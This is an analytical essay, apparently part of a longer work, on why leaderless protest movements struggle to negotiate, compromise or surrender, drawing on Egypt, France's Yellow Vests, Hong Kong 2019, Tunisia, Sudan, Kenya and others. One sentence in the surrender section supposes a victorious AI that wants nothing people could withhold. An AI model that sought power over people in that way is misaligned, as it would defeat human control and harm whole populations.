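The Egyptian government tried much harder to find people to negotiate with than anyone in New York did, because it was in danger of falling. On 6 February 2011, twelve days into the protests, Vice President Omar Suleiman met opposition parties, the Muslim Brotherhood and some young activists. The government announced that the participants had agreed to form a committee on constitutional reform. Many protesters in Tahrir Square replied that those at the meeting didn't represent them and that there was nothing to discuss until Mubarak left. Officials' efforts with Wael Ghonim also failed.

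Mubarak had already promised not to stand in the election due that September. A recognised leader might well have accepted this promise and the committee and sent everyone home, which would have given Mubarak seven months to divide the opposition and arrest its organisers. Because nobody could accept on the protesters' behalf, the protests went on, strikes spread, and on 11 February he resigned. This supports Tufekci's point that such movements can't be "negotiated away behind closed doors". The lack of a leader also meant that nobody could bargain for the protesters over who would replace Mubarak, and the army took power.

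A government also has reason to bribe a leader who can send people home. In the earlier example, the government gains 60 by making the concession to a leader who can guarantee calm. If it can instead satisfy that leader with a ministry it values at only 5, it gains 95. Organisers in Kenya said they presented no leader partly because a leader could be co-opted. Student unions in Hong Kong refused closed-door talks in 2019.

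Movements with leaders can also protect themselves against this. PRIO notes that other leaders in their movements held King and Gandhi to account, which kept most of their actions in line with what their supporters wanted. A delegation that must put any offer to a vote of members is also hard to buy off, if the movement has a membership and everyone accepts the vote.

### The Yellow Vests

France's Yellow Vests won more than many unions do in negotiations, and they did it without negotiating. The movement, named after the safety vests that French drivers must carry, began on 17 November 2018, when more than 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts across France to protest a planned rise in fuel tax. They had organised mainly on Facebook, without officers.

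Within ten days, eight people had come forward as spokespeople, and many other Yellow Vests immediately disputed their right to speak for the movement. When Prime Minister Édouard Philippe invited them to talks on 30 November, only two came, and one left almost at once because the government would not let him broadcast the meeting live. Another group of moderates planned to see the prime minister on 4 December, but withdrew after its members received death threats from other protesters.

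The government conceded anyway. On 4 December, three days after rioters damaged the Arc de Triomphe, Philippe suspended the tax rise, and the next day the government dropped it for all of 2019. On 10 December President Emmanuel Macron promised an extra 100 euros a month for low-paid workers, as well as tax cuts on overtime pay and for many pensioners. The whole package cost around 10 billion euros.

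A government doesn't need anyone to promise calm if a concession will persuade people to stay at home. With the figures used earlier, a concession costing 40 is worthwhile if it removes more than 40 per cent of the trouble. By the interior ministry's count, turnout fell from 136,000 on 8 December to 66,000 a week later. Cold weather, tiredness and a terrorist attack in Strasbourg probably contributed. Turnout rose again in January, to 84,000 on one Saturday, and smaller protests continued for months.

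The Yellow Vests had less success with one of their most popular demands, a right for citizens to call binding national referendums. Macron rejected it in April 2019, while offering further tax cuts. He might also have refused a well-organised party. But a referendum law has to specify how many signatures are needed, which subjects are excluded and what parliament may do afterwards, and the Yellow Vests had nobody who could agree to a compromise on these points.

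Governments may also refuse a first concession because they expect it to lead to a second. PRIO describes early work by the political scientist Sooyeon Kang, who found that accommodating leaderless movements emboldened them to ask for more. In Lebanon in 2019, the government agreed to major economic changes, and protesters then demanded an overhaul of the political system. Protesters benefit from this if the government keeps giving way, but a government that has seen it happen elsewhere has a reason to use force at the start, especially if nobody can tell it where the demands will end.

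### Why surrender needs authority

For a losing group, however, the same absence of authority is an obstacle to negotiating surrender. Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at RAND, studied how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. He defined surrender as an agreement between the two sides to skip the final round of fighting, according to Amrine's (1958) review of his book *Strategic Surrender*. The loser still has something to offer because it could inflict heavy losses in that last round. But it can make this offer only if someone can order its forces to stop.

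Kecskemeti therefore saw a contradiction in the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender. Taken to its limit, the demand meant refusing to deal with the enemy's rulers at all and waiting for them to fall. As Amrine puts the argument, this meant hoping for a complete vacuum of power, in which nobody would have the authority to surrender.

Germany came close to this in May 1945. Hitler was dead, and Admiral Karl Dönitz led what remained of the government. He sent General Alfred Jodl to negotiate with the Western Allies, but Jodl had to telegraph for authority to sign an unconditional surrender. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, an Italian collection on military history, reproduces the message in which Jodl wrote, "I see no other options but signature or chaos." The Spectator (1945) remarked days later that the German army had regained enough control for an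 orderly capitulation. In Tunisia two years earlier, by contrast, General Hans-Jürgen von Arnim had told the British that he couldn't carry out their orders because he had lost control of his troops.

Winners have often taken care to preserve somebody who can surrender. The strategist Thomas Schelling gives two examples in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). In 1847 the American general Winfield Scott halted outside Mexico City because he feared that advancing would scatter the officials he needed to negotiate with. In 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to stop fighting. A few soldiers never got the order or didn't believe it. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974, when his former commander flew in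 to relieve him of duty.

The best argument for a population under attack to have no leader may be that no one can then surrender on its behalf. If Scott needed officials to surrender Mexico, Mexicans who wanted to keep fighting were better off without them. In 1940 the French government signed an armistice for the whole country, and Kecskemeti shows that some of its members had mixed and sometimes corrupt motives. An attacker facing scattered groups with no common authority has to defeat or persuade each of them separately, which took decades with Onoda's small group.

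But people can also stop fighting without an order. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) argue in *Until the Bitter End?* that soldiers fight only if they expect their comrades to do the same, so surrender spreads from one battle to another. Kecskemeti himself describes the German surrender as a series of local surrenders that added up to a general one. A leaderless resistance could dissolve in the same way, as each group heard that others had given up, without anyone obtaining terms in return.

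Terms can be worth a great deal even to the losing side. France kept partial sovereignty for a time. Dönitz stalled the Western Allies while his troops went on fighting in the east, and between two and a half and three million German soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance. Schelling points out that Japan's government had real bargaining power because the United States wanted its cooperation. If nobody can surrender, an attacker who would have accepted terms may have to keep killing people. This assumes the winner wants something the losers can withhold, which might not be true if the winner is an AI.

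### What pressure can win by itself

Pressure alone is most likely to work when the opponent can grant the demand at once, without the protesters' help, and everyone can see whether it has done so. Such demands include cancelling a tax, withdrawing a bill and resigning. Drivers could see that the tax had not gone up after the Yellow Vest protests, even without a signed agreement. A movement can also defend such a gain without an agreement, as long as the government believes that people would return to the streets.

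Two sides need an agreement when each has to keep doing something that depends on what the other does. Protesters may be willing to leave a square only if the government doesn't prosecute them afterwards, and rebels may hand over weapons in stages as they receive seats in a government. After a dictator falls, the old regime's officers may accept elections only if the new rulers promise not to jail them. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons for nonviolent activism in an era of digital authoritarianism* argues that the lack of leaders in recent uprisings makes it harder to negotiate with what remains of a regime and to commit both sides to lasting reforms.

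A movement also needs a way to agree when its members want different things. The council may eventually give up on the road if the thirty neighbours keep up the blockade, which would satisfy all of them. But if the council will only offer the noise barrier or the wood, it can choose the cheaper one, announce it, and wait to see how many of the thirty go home.

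## Changing strategy in Hong Kong in 2019

Hong Kong's protesters in 2019 are the main counterexample to tactical freeze. They kept inventing forms of protest for more than six months, while the crowd at Gezi Park could not agree on anything new to do. The Hong Kong protesters still could not trade one demand for another or call off the protests.

A movement adapts tactically when it changes how, when or where it applies pressure, and strategically when it changes what it is trying to win or how it expects the pressure to win it. If the police start reaching the building site before the thirty neighbours do, blocking the quarry that supplies the site is a tactical adaptation. Settling for a route around the wood and sending somebody to tell the council is a strategic one, and so is giving up blockades to run a candidate for the council.

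### What protesters learned from 2014

The Umbrella Movement of 2014 had visible leaders and fixed sites. It grew out of a proposal by Benny Tai, a legal scholar, to occupy main roads in the financial district until the authorities conceded democratic reform. When the occupation began on 28 September, police fired tear gas, and the crowds that came out in response set up several camps. The protesters stayed for 79 days but won no concession on reform. According to *Hong Kong's Summer of Uprising* (Lee, Yuen and colleagues, 2019), the police mostly held back after the first week and the government let the inconvenience turn people against the protesters.

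The leaders had only partial control. *No Leaders, Only the Masses* (Cheng and Yuen, 2025) describes a hybrid of formal leaders and self-mobilised protesters who thought of themselves as leaderless, and traces the opposition's later divisions to it. On 30 November 2014, student leaders finally tried to escalate by occupying another main road, but police soon cleared it. Hong Kong Free Press reports that many protesters in 2019 looked back on that failure.

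Courts later convicted nine leading figures of the movement, and four went to prison for eight to 16 months. In Good Authority's *The Hong Kong protests have been going on for months* (2019), the political scientist Daniel Mattingly argues that the arrests after 2014 discouraged people from leading openly.

Many protesters also liked having no leaders. Lee, Yuen and their co-authors surveyed 12,231 people at 19 protests between June and August 2019, 61 per cent of whom had taken part in the Umbrella Movement. When asked about leadership, about 73 per cent agreed that leaderless protests were more effective than protests with leaders, and about 74 per cent agreed that leaderless protests represented them better. Only 4.5 per cent had come with an organisation. People who disliked leaderless protests may have stayed at home.

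Protesters summed up the lessons in slogans. "Be water", a phrase from the martial arts star Bruce Lee, meant appearing somewhere, leaving before the police could surround the crowd, and never defending a site. "No main stage" meant that no person or group could speak for everyone. Under a third rule, protesters would not split or inform on one another. Peaceful protesters would not condemn those who fought the police, who in turn would leave peaceful marches alone. In the surveys, 85 per cent of respondents thought combining peaceful and confrontational action worked best.

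### How a proposal became a protest

Proposals usually appeared on LIHKG, a local web forum similar to Reddit. Lee, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Affordances, movement dynamics, and a centralized digital communication platform* that LIHKG suited the movement because everyone could see the same lists of the most popular posts at that moment, that day and that week, whereas Facebook shows each user a different selection. Users' reactions determined which posts made the lists, so the forum worked like a continuous vote. The lists probably also helped create common knowledge, since anyone reading a popular proposal knew that many others were reading it too.

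Users could not follow one another or display a reputation score, which made it hard to build a personal following. They needed a local internet provider to comment, according to Digital Asia Hub. This made it harder for people outside Hong Kong to manipulate the discussion, but it would not have kept out the local police.

People then used the messaging app Telegram to carry out proposals. Public channels spread news, large groups handled tasks such as first aid, and small private groups planned particular actions. The Diplomat's *Inside Hong Kong’s Leaderless Uprising* (2019) describes groups of five to ten people who each decided which LIHKG proposals to take up. On 23 August, four days after somebody suggested it on LIHKG, more than 200,000 people formed a human chain across the city, modelled on one across the Baltic states in 1989.

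LIHKG users also enforced the rule against splitting. *Decentralized yet Unifying* (Leung, Hsiao and Garimella, 2022) analysed millions of posts and found that expressions of solidarity increased even as tactics became more radical. It argues that users promoted posts that stressed unity and penalised divisive ones. This spared the movement feuds like those of 2014, but probably also made it harder to argue in public that a popular tactic was a mistake.

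### Where the protesters adapted well

After each weekend's protests, people started dozens of new online threads to review what had happened and propose plans for the next weekend. Protesters moved from the government district to residential neighbourhoods, the airport, shopping malls and workplaces. They had no camps to defend, so the authorities could not simply wait for one neighbourhood to lose patience with the protests.

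Protesters could also correct a mistake. On 13 August, protesters at the airport stopped passengers from boarding their flights and assaulted a man they took for an undercover agent. Video of the incident gave the movement's opponents something to rally around. LIHKG users discussed an apology in dozens of threads, and the next day some protesters returned to the airport to apologise. After a month of violent weekends, protesters agreed that the march on 18 August should be calm. It was, and the organisers claimed 1.7 million participants. The government made no immediate concession, and a week later protesters were fighting the police again.

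The protests also defeated the extradition bill. Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, suspended it on 15 June, after a huge march on 9 June and a blockade of the legislature on 12 June. She announced its full withdrawal on 4 September. The blockade had no central organiser, but the leaderless part of the movement deserves only part of the credit, because the Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition of established groups, had organised the march.

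By September, withdrawing the bill was no longer enough for most people. Since mid-July, more protesters had named police conduct than the bill as a very important reason for coming. In a poll of the general population just after Lam announced the withdrawal, 76 per cent said it was not enough.

In November 2019 pro-democracy candidates won 388 of the 479 seats on Hong Kong's district councils. This was the nearest the movement came to strategic adaptation, because people who had been pressuring officials now took office themselves. But candidates and parties contested those seats, and electoral law determined who won. The councils also dealt mainly with local matters, so controlling them did not enable the opposition to grant any of the movement's demands.

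### An offer that nobody could accept

In early July Lam proposed private meetings with student leaders through the heads of two universities. Nine student unions and their federation refused in an open letter, published by Stand News as *大專學界致林鄭月娥女士之公開信* (2019). They wrote that they had "no right to represent protestors" in any kind of bargaining. They would consider a meeting only if Lam promised never to pursue protesters for anything done between 9 June and 1 July, and if it took place in public with representatives of many parts of society. They did not explain who would choose those representatives, a question the crowd at Gezi Park had been unable to settle.

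Lam then offered an open dialogue without preconditions, and student leaders rejected that too. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Jimmy Sham, who led the Civil Human Rights Front, asked whether the police would arrest people before or after the talks. His worry was reasonable and illustrates the commitment problem well.

Like the students, Lam could not have made a binding offer if they had met that summer. Before a meeting of Chinese officials on 7 August, she sent Beijing a report suggesting that withdrawing the bill could help defuse the crisis. The Daily Star's *China rejected HK plan*, a Reuters story based on three people with direct knowledge, says that Beijing refused and ordered her not to yield to any other demand at that time. In a leaked recording, Lam told business leaders that she had to serve two masters.

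### "Five demands, not one less"

The protesters wanted the government to withdraw the bill, stop calling the protests riots, drop charges against those arrested, set up an independent inquiry into the police, and introduce universal suffrage. A list of demands appeared on LIHKG on 12 June, and people revised it over the following days. They dropped an early demand for Lam's resignation, which only about half of those surveyed later in the summer considered very important. So a leaderless movement could change its aims, at least while it was still deciding on them.

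After that, the list became fixed in the slogan "Five demands, not one less". A negotiator might have started with the demand for an inquiry into the police. More than 90 per cent of protesters surveyed called it very important, and about 80 per cent of the public supported it, as did many in the business elite. The movement could have offered to stop protests for a month in return for an inquiry, then decided whether to resume them. But nobody could make such an offer, and putting the inquiry first would have meant telling the people facing riot charges that they came second.

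The list of five demands also united people who wanted different things. A 17-year-old protester told The Diplomat that she had joined because Hong Kong had no democracy. A 29-year-old lawyer who called himself C said that his ultimate aim was independence from China, though surveys consistently showed little support for it. Protesters like these could march for the same demands as long as nobody asked which compromise they would accept. In the South China Morning Post's *Can Hong Kong’s extradition protesters succeed without a leader?*, Jonathan Pinckney, who studies civil resistance, expected the lack of leaders to help unity but make compromises harder.

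### Starting and stopping

LIHKG and Telegram were much more useful for starting actions than for stopping them. A human chain can go ahead with enough volunteers while people who dislike the idea stay at home, but a truce needs almost everybody because a few dozen people can break it.

On 26 June protesters surrounded the police headquarters. Eddie Chu, a legislator, and Joshua Wong, who had become famous in 2014, called a vote on whether to end the siege, but the crowd refused to take part. Five days later a few hundred people outside the legislature spent almost an hour debating what to do next, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hong Kong protests*. About three quarters of them voted to break in. When lawmakers tried to stop people from smashing the windows, protesters pulled them away. "Nobody can call someone off," said the political scientist Edmund Cheng, who doubted that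 the people who voted were the ones who then vandalised the building.

Lai and Sing (2020), in *Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong*, argue that decentralised decision-making brought risks as well as benefits. Anonymous participants with different goals and tolerance for risk could not discuss tactics thoroughly, so they tended to underestimate the dangers. Lai and Sing also think that growing violence reduced the movement's legitimacy.

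Violence grew, and by October some protesters were beating opponents and wrecking shops that openly supported the government. One person died of injuries inflicted by protesters. Support for escalating the protests rose from 39 per cent of those surveyed on 1 July to 44 per cent on 18 August, although some of the rise may have come from moderates dropping out.

It is less clear that this cost the movement much public support in 2019. In September about 70 per cent of the public thought that the police had used excessive violence, and about 40 per cent said the same of the protesters. The opposition won its landslide in the district elections after the worst fighting of the year. Police tactics had also become harsher, and many people seem to have blamed the government for what followed.

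### The sieges of two universities

On 11 November fighting broke out between police and protesters at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The police reported firing 1,576 rounds of tear gas and 1,312 rubber bullets the next day. The standoff lasted five days and wrecked parts of the campus. Soon afterwards police surrounded protesters inside the Polytechnic University. Others repeatedly tried to rescue those trapped, and the siege continued until the end of the month.

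After five months of avoiding fixed sites, protesters were now defending two. Rowena He, who taught history at the Chinese University, gives a first-hand account of the standoff there in *To Lead or Not to Lead* (2020). She found that even participants who wanted to leave felt they would be letting down the supporters who brought them food and the people fighting at the front, and no one could tell them that they had done enough and should go home.

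She also argues that "no main stage" gave power to the wrong people. People with experience or knowledge kept quiet because offering direction could look like claiming the stage. Radicals who did not necessarily speak for most protesters became the main stage in practice, and their uncompromising decisions left less room for negotiation. Freeman made a similar complaint about informal leaders in the women's movement.

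Rowena He bases this on her own observations and on conversations with students at one university, and advice that people never gave is hard to measure. But the crowds that refused Chu and Wong's vote and pulled lawmakers away from the windows fit her argument. So does a remark by Ventus Lau, who organised a large march in July and told The Christian Science Monitor that he worried less about his safety than about seeming to promote himself.

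### Leaderless or "leaderful"?

Some scholars think "leaderless" is the wrong word for the Hong Kong movement. They prefer "leaderful", meaning that many people led, each in a limited way and usually without a title. Somebody had to write slogans, apply for permits, recruit marshals and run first-aid channels. Lau's march relied on about 20 volunteers who each ran their own Telegram group. Experienced activists submitted the applications for most of the marches that the police approved.

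Liang and Lee (2021), in *Opinion leadership in a leaderless movement*, tested part of this idea on millions of LIHKG comments. Influence was very unequal, as Freeman would have expected. But it shifted between users more often in discussions of the movement than of other subjects, which does not fit her picture of a settled clique, although it became more stable over time. The radicals whom Rowena He describes may therefore not have dominated the forum, even if they dominated the barricades.

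In *Three Vistas of Hong Kong*, Veg (2026) reviews three recent books on the movement and finds that all emphasise its unusual form of leadership. Ming-sho Ho, who calls it collective improvisation, catalogued 1,770 protests and found that 63 per cent had no official organiser. Edmund Cheng and Samson Yuen, who use the term "leaderful", give more weight to existing networks and to the people who linked them.

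"Leaderful" describes how the protests were organised better than "leaderless" does, but the distinction matters less for bargaining. If a hundred people can each start a march, none of them can promise that the others will stay at home. Bud Lau, an insurance agent who helped with Ventus Lau's march, said that "we cannot give orders" because everyone was a volunteer.

### What better organisation could have won

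Leadership was only one of several differences between the Umbrella Movement of 2014, which had leaders and won nothing, and the 2019 movement, which had none and defeated a bill. In 2014 opponents of the occupation outnumbered its supporters in most polls, and business leaders were united against it. In 2019 about two thirds of the public opposed sending Hong Kong residents to the mainland for trial, and many business people feared for their own assets. The Umbrella Movement also wanted Beijing to change how Hong Kong chose its government, whereas the first protesters in 2019 only wanted officials to drop the bill.

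When Lam suspended the bill on 15 June, a recognised leadership might have declared victory or might equally have pressed on, as the Civil Human Rights Front did by organising an even larger march the next day. The Front's demand for formal withdrawal made sense, since the government could have revived a suspended bill once the crowds had gone.

Leaders might have made better use of the divisions in the business elite. Many tycoons kept their distance from the government's position until the sixth week, when state media attacked their silence. A movement with trusted representatives could have quietly asked them to press Beijing for an inquiry into the police. But Beijing had told Lam not to hold one. Its refusals were not always final, since it refused to let her withdraw the bill and then allowed it a few weeks later. It seems much less likely that it would have allowed an inquiry, because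 it was relying on the police to end the protests.

Better control over the crowd might have mattered more. On 21 July protesters defaced the national emblem at Beijing's Liaison Office in Hong Kong, and Veg thinks this was surely a turning point for the central government. Leaders whom the protesters obeyed could have kept them away from the building. Veg also complains that all three books pay too little attention to how officials in Hong Kong and Beijing made their decisions. Without knowing this, it is hard to say what restraint would have achieved.

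The opposition became better organised in 2020, when it held unofficial primaries to choose its candidates for the legislature. The primaries were peaceful and gave the movement an agreed way to pick people who could speak for it. The authorities prosecuted 47 of those involved under the new National Security Law, which suggests that a strong and orderly opposition worried Beijing at least as much as a disorderly one. But Beijing had already decided to crack down before the primaries, so the prosecutions do not show how it would have treated an organised opposition a year earlier.

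Beijing might have ended Hong Kong's autonomy anyway. Veg cites the political economist Ho-fung Hung's comparison with Tibet, which came under Chinese control in 1951 with a promise of autonomy that lasted until an uprising in 1959. Better organisation could perhaps have delayed or softened the crackdown, but it is much harder to see how it could have won universal suffrage from a government that controlled the rules, could bring in its own laws, and did not need Hong Kong's votes.

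### After the National Security Law

Beijing imposed the National Security Law in mid-2020, after the pandemic had emptied the streets, and Hong Kong added a security ordinance of its own in 2024. Prosecutors charged the organisers and candidates of the primaries, the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, the editors of Stand News, and the organisers of the annual vigil for victims of the Tiananmen massacre. Beijing also restructured the legislature so that officials vet every candidate.

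Having no leaders did not protect ordinary protesters. By 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press figures cited by Veg, the police had arrested 10,279 people over the protests, including 1,754 under 18, and prosecutors had charged 2,961. More than 7,000 cases remained unresolved, with no time limit for bringing charges. A government with enough police and patience could pursue the members of a dispersed movement one by one, as well as the parties, unions and newspapers that the movement had relied on. Many organisations disbanded, often citing pressure.

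By one economist's estimate, about 300,000 residents moved abroad between 2021 and 2024. Those who stayed have shown little enthusiasm for the new system. About 2.94 million people voted in the district elections of 2019, but only 1.31 million voted for the legislature in 2025, when there were no pro-democracy candidates. The pro-Beijing camp won 1.27 million votes in 2025, not many more than in 2019. Low turnout is weak evidence of a surviving movement, though, since not voting takes no coordination and people do it for many reasons.

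Hong Kong looked quiet after 2014 because the large protests had stopped, but activists founded dozens of neighbourhood and professional groups. Members of one group repaired poor residents' homes for free and talked politics while they worked. Many organisers of the 2019 rallies came out of this community work, so people and skills passed from one movement to the next through a network that hardly anyone noticed.

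Something similar may still exist, but it would now be much harder to sustain. Rowena He reports that after the security law, students no longer felt safe speaking online or by telephone. Most of the people who marched in 2019 are still alive and at liberty, and many probably still want what they wanted then, but they have lost the open forums where they could find out how many others agreed.

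## Winning and holding gains

Hong Kong's protesters defeated the extradition bill, but less than a year later Beijing imposed a much harsher law. Winning a concession, removing a ruler and keeping a new settlement are different achievements. If the thirty neighbours get the council to cancel the road, they have won a concession. If they force the council leader to resign, they have removed a ruler, but the next leader may also support the road. To keep a new settlement, they need a rule that protects the wood, councillors willing to apply it, and a way to fight back if a developer later tries to get it repealed.

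A government makes a concession when it expects more trouble from refusing than from agreeing. A ruler falls when soldiers, officials and allies stop obeying, and a crowd can bring this about even if its members agree only that the ruler must go. A political settlement, however, requires people to write rules, win elections, run ministries and defend the result for years, often against their own former allies.

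A crowd can skip much of this work if a trusted institution already has the necessary authority. Global Platforms' *Across That Fine Line*, an essay from a network that works with young activists, gives the example of South Korea, where the president declared martial law in December 2024. Crowds went to the National Assembly rather than the presidential palace and blocked soldiers from entering. Inside, 190 legislators voted the decree down before sunrise. Parliament impeached the president within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him four months later, so the protesters never had to set up a court or agree on a successor.

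Chile's protesters had less success when they had to help create a new constitution. Their 2019 uprising led to a process for writing one, but voters rejected two successive drafts. By then, according to Global Platforms, public support for the process had collapsed and public debate had shifted to crime.

### Egypt after Mubarak

When Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011, a council of generals took over, suspended the constitution and decided when Egyptians would vote. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in 1928, was the main civilian organisation ready for an election. It had branches across the country, charities and a disciplined membership. An alliance led by its party won nearly half of the about 500 seats in the parliamentary elections of 2011–12, while an alliance of young revolutionaries and small left-wing parties won fewer than a dozen.

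The lack of coordination may have left the people who had filled Tahrir Square without a candidate in the runoff of the 2012 presidential election. In the first round, in May, the Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won about 25 per cent of the vote, and Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister, won about 24 per cent. Two candidates who had backed the uprising, a left-wing nationalist and a former Brotherhood member, won about 21 and 17 per cent. They had more votes together than either Morsi or Shafik, but neither withdrew for the other, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. Some of their supporters would no doubt have refused to switch. In the runoff, Egyptians had to choose between the Brotherhood and the old regime, and Morsi narrowly won.

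The Brotherhood could not hold its gains either. In November 2012 Morsi issued a decree that barred the courts from overturning his decisions, which turned much of the country against him. After enormous protests the following summer, the army under General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed him. In August 2013 security forces killed more than 800 people, by Human Rights Watch's count, while clearing the Brotherhood's main protest camp in Cairo. The government then banned the Brotherhood and jailed many of the secular organisers of 2011 as well. Sisi has been president since 2014.

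Organisation therefore explains why the Brotherhood, and not the young people in the square, won the elections. It doesn't explain why the Brotherhood then lost power to the army, which was also a hierarchy and had the weapons.

Egypt's outcome was not unusual. The New Republic's review of a book by the journalist Vincent Bevins, which covers mass protests in ten places during the 2010s, notes that repression has arguably deepened in Bahrain, Egypt and Hong Kong. Brazil and Turkey ended up with right-wing authoritarian leaders, and Yemen had a civil war that killed nearly 400,000 people. But Bevins chose the most disruptive protests, so his ten places are not a fair sample of protest movements.

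### Tunisia's trade unions

The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT, from its French initials) belonged to neither the old regime nor the Islamists. It had hundreds of thousands of members and offices in every region. Many of its local branches joined the uprising of December 2010 well before its national leaders did.

In 2013 gunmen assassinated two left-wing politicians, and opposition members walked out of the elected assembly that was writing a constitution. The UGTT brought in the employers' federation, the human rights league and the lawyers' association to mediate with it. After months of talks, the government led by Ennahda, the main Islamist party, agreed to hand over to a cabinet without party politicians. In return, the opposition came back to help finish the constitution, which the assembly adopted in January 2014. The four organisations won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015.

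Each side in these talks could deliver what it promised. The UGTT could call or cancel a general strike, and Ennahda's leaders could get their members to accept giving up office. But Tunisia had other advantages. Its army was small and had mostly stayed out of politics. Ennahda also had a strong reason to compromise, because it had just watched Egypt's generals overthrow Morsi.

The settlement lasted seven and a half years, until President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament in July 2021. Many Tunisians celebrated, because years of elections had brought them unstable governments and few jobs. Saied later dissolved parliament and held a referendum on a constitution that gave him far more power. Only about three in ten voters took part. The UGTT hesitated at first, partly because many of its own members disliked the parties that Saied had pushed aside. Protests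 against what the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called his "self-coup" were still going on two years later, but the organisations that had brokered the settlement, including the UGTT, could not make it popular or restore it.

### Sudan's neighbourhood committees

The Sudanese uprising that began in December 2018 combined two kinds of organisation. An association of doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals announced the protests, and hundreds of neighbourhood "resistance committees" got people onto the streets. In April 2019 the army removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for thirty years. Protesters stayed camped outside army headquarters to demand civilian rule, and in June security forces attacked the camp and killed more than 100 people.

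That August a coalition of parties, unions and professional groups signed an agreement to share power with the generals. The coalition had recognised negotiators but no way to enforce the agreement, and in October 2021 the generals seized full control. The committees then led the resistance under the slogan "no negotiation, no partnership, no legitimacy". During the following year, committees in different regions drafted political charters, discussed them locally and worked to merge them into a common programme. The crowd at Gezi Park never managed this, but the generals still ignored the programme.

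In April 2023 war broke out between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that had joined the coup. Many committee members turned to relief work and helped set up "emergency response rooms", which ran communal kitchens, kept clinics open and helped people escape the fighting. The volunteers often worked in places that international agencies could not reach, and both sides arrested or killed some of them.

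Few dispersed networks have survived worse conditions. The committees kept their members' trust and found new work to do after much of the state had collapsed. Each neighbourhood could feed people without permission from the next, but a ceasefire needed the consent of two armies, and neither army depended on the volunteers for anything. Against Bashir, the protesters had found people whose cooperation he needed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) notes that professional associations helped to bring him down by withdrawing their cooperation.

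### Kenya after the finance bill

Kenya's protesters won a clear concession in June 2024. After crowds stormed parliament, President William Ruto withdrew the finance bill, which would have raised taxes to help manage the public debt. By then the slogans had widened from "Reject the Finance Bill" to "Ruto Must Go" and "Reject the IMF".

The protesters had no leader for Ruto to win over, so he sought support from the established opposition. In July he dismissed nearly his whole cabinet, and he gave several of the vacant posts to allies of Raila Odinga, the veteran opposition leader. This strengthened his position without any deal with the protesters.

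Ndung'u and Wanjiru point out in the Journal of Democracy that withdrawing the bill left the debt in place, and that a new finance bill passed in 2025. Dhar (2026) goes further in *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?*, saying the old bill has returned "clause by clause, in quieter legislation". A tax protest can block one bill fairly easily because everyone knows when parliament will vote on it. Spotting the same taxes in later bills requires people who read legislation every month, and a crowd has no particular reason to gather over any one clause.

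The two organisers ask whether decentralised coordination is enough for a movement to keep what it has won and fight the next battle from a stronger position. In the summary printed with Annabaa's Arabic version of the essay, their answer is mostly discouraging, because the movement had trouble making decisions, holding people to account and building lasting institutions, and it lost momentum while repression continued. This is strong evidence because the two helped to run the uprising and still defend its structure.

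The government also learned from 2024. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that dozens of people died in the protests of 2024 and dozens more in 2025, and that security forces abducted many young activists. On 25 June 2026, the second anniversary of the storming of parliament, police put roadblocks on the main roads into Nairobi and sealed off the centre, which *Bringing Guns and Tanks to a Knife Fight* (allAfrica, 2026) calls "pre-emptive territorial denial". Many people marked the day online instead, by changing their profile pictures, sharing tributes and joining candle-lighting campaigns (Mutura, *Dead or evolving?*).

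Ruto was still in office in mid-2026. Some of the protesters have turned to electoral politics. *Kenya's Gen Z Protest Movement Is Preparing to Govern* (Oyoo, 2025) describes a left-wing alliance that helped to organise protests and now wants to win power through elections. Kenya's next general election is due in 2027.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

In Bangladesh, students began protesting in mid-2024 against a quota system for government jobs. Police detained six of their coordinators in July and released a video in which the six called off the protests. Other coordinators kept protesting and said the statement had been forced. The state killed an estimated 1,400 people, but on 5 August Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. Detaining the coordinators had not stopped the protests, much as detaining Wael Ghonim had not stopped those in Egypt.

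Bangladesh's students did better than Egypt's in the months that followed. They proposed the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus to head an interim government, the president and the army accepted him, and student coordinators joined his cabinet. Some of them later founded a party. But Dhar reports that the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which dates from the 1970s and had governed before, won two thirds of the seats in the February 2026 election. An Islamist party became the main opposition, and the students' party became a minor one. The new ruling party has enough seats to decide which of the interim government's planned major constitutional changes to carry out.

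Nepal's uprising was much quicker. In September 2025 the government banned social media platforms, and within two days Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli was out of office. A peaceful march turned into a riot, and crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes. Dhar puts the deaths at 77 or more. With no government left, activists debated on Discord, a chat platform, and picked Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister.

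Karki's selection is a partial exception to the rule that leaderless movements can't choose representatives. The activists had an online forum, a short list of names and a vacancy that the president and the army urgently wanted to fill. Karki also only had to restore order and hold an election within six months, and it is easier to agree on a respected caretaker than on a programme for the next five years. When Nepalis voted in March 2026, they rewarded an anti-corruption party "of engineers and television presenters", in Dhar's phrase, that had held seats in parliament since 2022.

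Protesters may not control the soldiers who help them remove a president. In Madagascar, young people protested in September 2025 against power cuts and water shortages. According to allAfrica's *Is Gen Z Reshaping Africa's Political Landscape?*, President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government on 29 September and fled with French military help on 13 October. At least 22 people died. An army unit's refusal to fire on the protesters was decisive, but the unit's colonel then took power himself. By July 2026, Dhar writes, the colonel was consolidating a military regime, arresting leaders of the movement and receiving Russian weapons.

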